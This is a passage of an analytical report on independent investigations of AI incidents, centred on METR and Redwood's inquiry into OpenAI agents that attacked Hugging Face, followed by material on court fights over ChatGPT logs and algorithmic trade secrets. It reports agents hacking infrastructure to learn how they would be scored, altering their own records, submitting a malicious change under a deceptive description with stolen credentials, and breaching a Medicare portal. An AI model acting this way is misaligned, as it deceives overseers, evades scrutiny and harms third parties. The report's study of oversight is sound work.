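Reading the agents' reasoning changed the account of what they were after. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Hugging Face had counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, but a list of actions does not explain why the agents took them. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Although OpenAI was not running any such check, the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly, so they attacked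 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had altered, so possession of the records did not guarantee their reliability.

METR's blog post had also listed what a full investigation would need. Readers can use The Decoder's summary of that list to compare the request with what OpenAI allowed.

| What METR said a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
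|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents; no access to the internal model that ran the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A little over 90% of the agents' message-board activity from 7 to 13 July; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
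| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For more depth, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, plus time to write |

The investigators' lack of access to the main model involved probably mattered most. They could describe what the agents did in one week but could not test, for instance, whether the agents would still have cheated on solvable tasks. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that OpenAI alone decided whether anyone could examine the model.

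The dates also excluded a lot. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and then compromised the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The compromise affected the evidence, because agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had edited the board in any way that mattered, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from those last days.

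On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system and erased the messages on an earlier board. No one yet knew that those messages were evidence. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and otherwise had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

### How they checked for gaps

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When the investigators arrived, they found about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and about 150,000 reconstructed board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of entries, though the full set came only late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, then sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of data. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time. It chose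 to go ahead with the data the investigators already had and invited them back to ask questions about it.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. So most of the activity the investigators had come to examine was missing from their transcripts.

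OpenAI then gave the investigators another set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search much like one they had proposed. On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

The method is worth copying because it let outsiders with no power to seize records show that OpenAI had given them too few, and OpenAI corrected this. It worked because nearly all the relevant agents left traces on a shared message board, which could be compared with the transcripts. If each agent had worked alone, the investigators would have had nothing to compare the transcripts with. The board's contents also came from OpenAI, so the test was better suited to finding an accidental omission than a deliberate one.

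The extra material changed the findings as well. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had succeeded in altering some records. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to an agent directing hundreds of others. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote afterwards that their understanding had "shifted greatly" during that visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published something much weaker or nothing at all.

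Even six days was too short to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis agents never clearly identified this as deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

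Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked whether OpenAI had allowed the use of a rival company's model for this work. Future agreements should settle this question, because an auditor limited to the audited company's product depends on that company for both the evidence and the means of analysing it.

### Redactions and restraint

OpenAI removed some material to protect its intellectual property. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, along with various figures, including some on the size of the agents' budgets.

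Most of these cuts leave the argument intact, but one stops readers from checking a number. A calculation suggested that technical resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. The investigators thought the true loss of activity was around 3–4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons for the lower estimate. The difference is minor here, but a similar cut would be harder to accept if it affected a more important figure.

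The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries almost the same statement. This is useful because readers can't judge what a redacted passage contained, but someone who has seen it can at least vouch that it was not decisive. According to METR, the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the earlier report but "had no editorial control".

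OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face report is harder to judge. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. Careful authors do this with any reviewer, but OpenAI was also the subject of the report and could decide whether to give the investigators access again.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. These considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission should count for more than the redactions when judging the report's independence, because readers can't see where an author chose to soften a sentence, whereas a redaction leaves a mark or a paraphrase.

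### Precedent or public relations

The investigators thought the investigation set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, shared unredacted transcripts and let busy staff answer their questions. Without them, the only report would have been OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

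Jackson and Ford also credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but they object that a company with a financial stake in the answer chose the investigators and decided what they could see. One LessWrong commenter went further, arguing that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut it, withdraw the free computing or simply not ask again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data when the first batch was inadequate.

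These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily. The arrangement can be a good precedent for companies willing to cooperate and still be a poor basis for overseeing those that aren't.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an inquiry into how models behaved, but not how managers designed and ran the system, may build the company's defence for it. The seven questions are open to this criticism. Six concern the models and the agents' conduct, and the seventh concerns the test. None covers who decided to restart the experiments on 7 July, two days after an outage had set off a security investigation. Jackson and Ford add that one OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May,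 and that another found signs of it on 27 June.

The public's main source on those decisions was OpenAI's own report. The company had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since begun inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. California sued in November over a matter the investigators had agreed not to examine. It alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

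Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to look for systemic failures to inform regulation. Arnold and Llerena, in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, call for a public agency that can investigate AI incidents in full. Nobody had asked METR and Redwood to assign legal blame, and a prosecutor might well need their sequence of events. But there is a risk that people will treat answers to seven questions as answers to every question about the incident.

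### Reviewers inside the companies

A reviewer that needs a company's permission can still criticize the company. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

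METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong point in favour of access by agreement, since someone with only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. Readers still cannot examine the examples, but they know that the omitted evidence was unfavourable to Anthropic.

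Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed another part of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of models automating AI research. It published its original review alongside an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. Anyone can therefore see how METR's opinion changed after Anthropic responded. The Hugging Face investigators published a detailed timeline of their drafts, which helps, but publishing the drafts themselves, with secrets removed, would have eased some of the suspicion about OpenAI's comments.

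Both companies have since made such access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ mainly in what the company can do before a report comes out.

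| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models with their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Approves which non-public evidence appears; no editorial control |
| Hugging Face investigation | Records supplied for seven questions and a fixed period | Can remove any non-public information |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
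| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look like the strongest of the four, although Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's new terms improve on the contract excerpts it released earlier, which required an assessor to get written approval before publishing. How much they improve depends on what counts as confidential. If the definition is broad, a company that may redact only confidential information can remove nearly as much as one that may redact anything non-public.

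An assessor who is already inside a company and knows its systems can ask for the right records on the first day of an investigation, which a team that arrives after an accident may be unable to do. The Hugging Face investigators reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack ended and spent much of their time finding out what data existed. But familiarity is also a risk, because assessors may come to see the people they are assessing as colleagues. Bank examiners face the same risk, but a bank cannot end their access by declining to renew an agreement.

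### Dismissed staff and a late warning

Investigators also depend on employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

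The public record does not show who is right. A company may have to act when even well-meaning staff mishandle secrets. But the dispute shows that a contract of this kind may specify what METR can see without specifying what an engineer can safely say. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, staff may answer the next investigators' questions but volunteer nothing else. Companies could reduce this problem by stating in each agreement which topics staff may discuss with the assessor and promising not to punish anyone for discussing them.

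An Australian case shows another limit. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

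Between the breach and the notice to Canberra, METR and Redwood agreed their terms with OpenAI, made all three visits and published their report. The agreement left out topics that METR had wanted to cover, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

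A delay like this can happen without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models turning to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A company that misclassifies an event may not look for others like it. An inquiry by agreement cannot start until the company has noticed an incident and decided to mention it. Some victims can raise the alarm themselves, as Hugging Face did, but others will not know they have anything to report. Legal duties to report incidents are meant to fill this gap.

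### How air accident investigators get the recorders

One LessWrong commenter wanted OpenAI to grant "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates air crashes. Its position is almost the reverse of METR's, because its access is set by law and the airline does not choose the investigators, the dates or the questions. Federal rules require an airline to notify the Board of an accident immediately and to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and related records until the Board's investigators take custody of them or release them. Under title 49 of the US Code, those investigators may enter the site, inspect any record connected with the accident, and examine and test the aircraft and its engines. The Board can also issue subpoenas.

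Air accident investigators have the power to test an engine they suspect. The equivalent in AI is running the model, but METR and Redwood could not run the model behind 95% of the agents.

Compulsory access is compatible with confidentiality. The same title restricts the Board's disclosure of trade secrets but allows it to publish them to protect health and safety, normally after hearing from the owner. The company can argue for a redaction, but the Board decides. The law also limits the release of cockpit voice recordings and bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies and crews therefore get some of the protection that defenders of confidential access want, but they have no right to refuse access.

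Air accident investigators also depend on the industry they investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board needs manufacturers' engineers to explain the aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts. It does the analysis itself and can punish participants that break the rules. In June 2024, during its inquiry into a Boeing 737 that had lost a door panel in flight, it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because the company had shared details with reporters. OpenAI, by contrast, held the power to cut off access while it was the company under investigation.

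The same inquiry also showed that investigators with a legal right to records still cannot get those that are missing or erased. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring recorders to keep 25 hours. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, told senators in a March 2024 letter that Boeing could find no paperwork for the work on the panel, and that security video from the factory no longer existed. Boeing kept such footage for 30 days, which is also how long many AI companies keep their business customers' logs.

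That remedy was available because the law already specified what a flight recorder must capture. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and the company said it could not reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An AI agency with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the transcripts on the first day, but they would still have lacked times for individual actions.

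## Whether users' rights open or close the logs

The people and businesses whose messages are in a chatbot's logs have their own claims over those records. They can use these claims to show outsiders what the system did, but the company that runs it can also cite the same claims as a reason to keep outsiders away from its logs. Pilots know that investigators may listen to the cockpit recorder after a crash, whereas the millions of people who use chatbots mostly didn't expect a stranger to read their messages, and business customers negotiated for confidentiality.

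### What users get from the contract

Most consumer terms let users keep whatever copyright exists in an answer. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 AI tools, downloaded between January and May 2025. Users own the output under the terms of 57 tools (66.3%), and the provider claims it outright under only four. Another 21 don't say whether users get any rights in it. Some contracts qualify the user's rights, such as OpenAI's, which assigns output to the user only "to the extent we acquire any rights".

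Most sets of terms also give the provider a non-exclusive licence, so both the provider and the user can use the material. The licence covers outputs under 54 sets of terms (62.8%) and users' inputs under 73 (84.9%). About half of the input licences are irrevocable, and 71% let the provider pass its rights to someone else.

How copyright is divided between user and provider should therefore rarely prevent an outsider from seeing a conversation. A user who owns an answer can publish it, and most providers have a licence broad enough to share it. However, half of the output licences let the provider use outputs only to run the service for its users, and a reluctant provider might argue that an audit falls outside that purpose. Owning an answer also doesn't entitle anyone to the records behind it, as in the refund example.

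Other clauses may discourage users from making conversations public. Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 tools require users to cover the provider's losses from certain legal claims, and 80% of those clauses apply to use of the service in general. A user who publishes a chat containing someone else's copyrighted text could, at least on paper, have to pay the provider's legal costs. About half of the terms require disputes to go to arbitration, which is usually private and gives each side less access to the other's records than a court would.

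### Donated and requested conversations

Anyone who has a copy of a chat can give it to researchers. WildChat, the collection of a million ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier, came from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. In return for access, users agreed to let the researchers collect and release their conversations. Automated filters flagged about 10% of the users' messages and 7% of the replies as toxic. Researchers could not have measured these rates by writing their own test questions, because the rates depend on what people ask.

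WildChat's users knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have left out private matters. They also reached the models through the researchers' website, where the instructions and filters could differ from those in the ChatGPT app. Researchers can avoid relying on a separate website by asking people to donate their ordinary chat histories, but the people who agree may not be typical. In the refund example, a shopper who had tricked the agent probably wouldn't donate the transcript.

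The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people another way to obtain records. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. These subject access requests cover data the company has derived about the person as well as data the person supplied. A European shopper could ask the retailer for a fraud score along with the chat, then give both to an investigator.

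Each access request covers only one person, so an investigator who wanted records of all 300 refunds would need up to 300 cooperative shoppers. A company can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. The same law also gives people rights to erasure, so some of the records an investigator needs may be deleted at another person's request.

### When the user has died

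After a user dies, relatives may need the chat history to see the system's replies, but the user can no longer request it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They had found months of ChatGPT conversations on their son's phone, so they could quote them in their complaint.

The estate of Suzanne Adams had much less evidence from the chats when it sued OpenAI that December. Adams's son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. He had posted videos of some of the chats online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full history.

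Both accounts come from the families' side of a lawsuit, but they show that access to the logs can depend heavily on an unlocked phone. Adams's estate represented the victim rather than the user, so it couldn't simply take over the son's contract with OpenAI. European law would not automatically have given the estate access either, because the General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people and lets each country make its own rules.

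A dead user may have wanted their chats to stay private, even from family, and the chats may also mention living people. A court can take both interests into account by ordering the company to produce only the relevant chats, or to show them only to the lawyers. Relatives, like other investigators, need to ask for the chats to be preserved before the company deletes them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

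The largest dispute over users' conversations arose from the copyright lawsuits that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had repeated their articles. In January 2025, they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws entitled them to it. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. Her *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete.

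OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation and a "dangerous precedent", but Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, kept the order in force in June, as Law360 reported. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Stein suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process. On that view, users' ability to delete chats had always been conditional.

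The order required OpenAI to save deleted chats, including those of people who had no part in the lawsuit. Someone who deleted a chat about an illness might reasonably have believed it would soon be gone. But without some duty to preserve chats, OpenAI's ordinary deletion schedule would have determined which evidence against the company survived. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended later in 2025.

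### Twenty million conversations

The parties then argued over how many logs the publishers could see. The publishers had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In July 2025 they asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more.

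Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, and of the API.

OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million chats for passages that matched the publishers' work and to hand over only the potentially relevant ones. The publishers wanted the whole sample. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

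A week later, OpenAI (2025) told Wang in a letter that removing names would not be enough, because its process was not designed to take out private information that did not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies. The *Times* had raised a similar concern when it resisted handing over 82,150 logs of its own use of AI. OpenAI also rejected the argument that the case's protective order made disclosure acceptable, writing, "No court would require Google to hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages".

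The letter's other main objection was that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of them contained relevant material, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI asked why lawyers and consultants should be able to read all the others. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

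OpenAI's point about privacy is serious. A chat that mentions a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job may identify its writer even without a name. The argument about relevance is weaker, because nobody can calculate how often something happens from the positive cases alone. A search designed by the company under investigation would also miss anything the company hadn't thought, or hadn't wanted, to look for.

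On 2 December, Wang refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and the protective order. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That balance depended on the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order.

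Stein also thought the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. This reasoning could make most chatbot logs available in litigation, since every user of a hosted chatbot sends messages to the company that runs it. It would not help an auditor without a lawsuit or the power to compel disclosure.

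OpenAI restricted how the publishers could use the data, describing "tight access controls" meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case. The users were not parties to the case, and OpenAI, which argued for their privacy, also had an interest in keeping the logs from its opponents. Its argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want someone independent to speak for users when a court weighs privacy against disclosure.

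### Redactions and the other 88 million

OpenAI had warned in November that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to produce the whole sample. The logs it delivered in December contained more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation by Wang's rough estimate. She called the logs "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before evidence gathering closed.

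The publishers say that even the second version hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. An investigator can lose evidence this way even when nobody refuses access. Xu and colleagues avoided this loss by designing their export around a single question. OpenAI used a general tool on conversations about every subject, so it was more likely to remove something that mattered.

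In March 2026, Wang's next order required OpenAI to produce sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations that it had collected for its own research, and to agree with the publishers on a way to protect users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the two sides were to discuss those protections in a confidential settlement conference. Because the conference was confidential, outsiders can't readily use the protections as a model.

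These logs were valuable because they predated OpenAI's filter against repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified about its data, and that its lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered OpenAI to make him available again.

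In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that the employee's second session revealed search tools that OpenAI had told the court it did not have. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions removed more than a million logs chosen for the sample of 20 million, and that a processing error removed another 731,402. OpenAI replaced the missing logs with other conversations, which the publishers say made the sample less representative.

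OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Much of the publishers' sanctions motion depends on testimony redacted from the public version, so readers can't judge the dispute over search tools for themselves.

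### What the logs contained

Most of what the public knows about the logs' contents comes from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a September brief in which the company asks the court to decide the publishers' claims in its favour. The brief's summaries of both sides' research are written to support OpenAI's case.

| Who did the study | What they examined | Result, according to OpenAI |
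|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | The sample of 20 million conversations | 24 cases of word-for-word repetition (0.00012%) |
| Experts for the publishers | Users' conversations | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles | No repetition |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
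| Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Partial repetition of under 2.6% of the works |

Only logs of real use can show how often a model repeated articles to ordinary users. Prompts designed to extract an article can establish only that the model is able to repeat it. In this case, the logs helped OpenAI, which had resisted producing them. Its figure of 24 in 20 million depends on counting all the conversations it had called irrelevant.

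The count covers only word-for-word repetition, not close summaries. The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. Their lowest rate would amount to less than one conversation in 20 million, so their experts can't all have divided by the same total. Still, if the publishers' experts also found rates this low, the surviving sample probably doesn't contain extensive verbatim copying.

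*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial. By then, their lawyers and experts had obtained more ChatGPT logs to prove copyright infringement than most independent researchers could hope to see for any purpose. But a researcher who wanted to study how ChatGPT responds to people in distress would have no right to open the same files.

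### Business customers' confidentiality

The 20 million conversations came from consumer accounts, so they reveal little about how businesses use AI. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI said it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of the enterprise ChatGPT logs. If OpenAI is right, the publishers would have to seek those logs from its customers. The publishers also allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs.

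Contracts can keep business customers' logs from outside auditors even when the provider has them. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers model terms for companies that buy AI services. Its co-authors include lawyers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One. Under these terms, a customer's confidential information includes everything the customer submits, whether or not it is marked confidential, as well as the customer's standing instructions to the model and any training of the model on the customer's data.

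Suppose the retailer in the refund example had signed such terms with the host, and the host had made the usual promise not to show confidential information to third parties. An auditor working for the laboratory asks the host for a month of requests. These contain the retailer's instructions and its shoppers' messages, so the host would break its promise by handing them over without the retailer's permission, a contractual exception for auditors or a legal order. If the auditor wanted a sample from 5,000 businesses, the host might need permission from each one.

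The model terms are a customer's opening position, and the toolkit includes compromises that a provider might accept. A business has good reasons to start there, including that it may owe its own clients confidentiality. OpenAI's business agreement makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so an auditor with legal authority could get records that a voluntary auditor could not.

The customer can also waive its protection. After the false refunds, the retailer would probably want an investigator to see its requests, and the host could then share them without breaking its promise to the retailer. The host might still withhold the laboratory's hidden reasoning as a trade secret, and the retailer can't waive the shoppers' privacy rights.

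Permission is harder to get when the customer is the one under suspicion. If shoppers accused the retailer of instructing its agent to refuse valid refunds, the standing instructions would be the best evidence, and the retailer would have a strong incentive to call them confidential. Before any dispute, a provider could write an exception into its contracts that allows a vetted auditor to read customers' logs under the same duty of secrecy. Customers who didn't want that could choose a zero-retention contract, if the provider offered one.

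## How courts have treated trade secrets in algorithms

Even if every customer agreed to open the logs, a company could still claim that the workings of its system are a trade secret. Courts have dealt with such claims for years, mostly in disputes over software much simpler than today's chatbots. The cases suggest that judges can let outsiders examine a system without destroying the secret, but that those outsiders can then tell others very little about what they found.

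### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

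Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed each factor or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judges reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge, could check the 21 questions and answers in it, and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong.

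Loomis could therefore check the program's inputs and see its output, but not how it calculated one from the other. He could find a wrong arrest count this way, but not a badly chosen weight or an unsuitable comparison group. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The judges did bar courts from using the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is. Any report that includes a score must warn the court that Northpointe has withheld its method, that nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. But a judge who reads the warning still can't work out how far to discount a particular score. Loomis was also a weak test of the principle, because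 the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

Outsiders have studied COMPAS without seeing its method. The Wisconsin judges cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of scores from 10,000 defendants in one Florida county, which found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this. The analysis needed only records of scores and later offences, much as Goyal and colleagues needed only outputs to estimate the fairness gap in their experiments. Those records could not have explained why Loomis got his score.

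### Teacher ratings that nobody could verify

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) to produce an index. A teacher with an index of −2.01 was rated "well below" average and one with −1.99 only "below", although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between the two. The district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

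SAS kept its code and calculations secret from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but also failed to reproduce the scores. No one could check a single score on its own, either. To correct one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

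In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), magistrate judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' main claim to proceed. The US Constitution requires a government employer to give such teachers a fair chance to contest the loss of their jobs, and Smith found that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed for drug use. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers' urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. A public agency might face a similar argument if it dismissed someone because of an AI system's output and then let the logs expire.

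Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The teachers still could not check their scores, but the district risked losing the right to act on them. The case then settled, and according to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

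This approach gives public agencies a reason to demand audit rights before they buy a system. It doesn't help people harmed by a private company, because the constitutional rule binds only the government. The ruling was also preliminary, and Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. In a footnote, he cited Loomis as an example of courts beginning to face similar questions, and noted that the risk score in that case was not the determining factor.

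### DNA software opened to the defence

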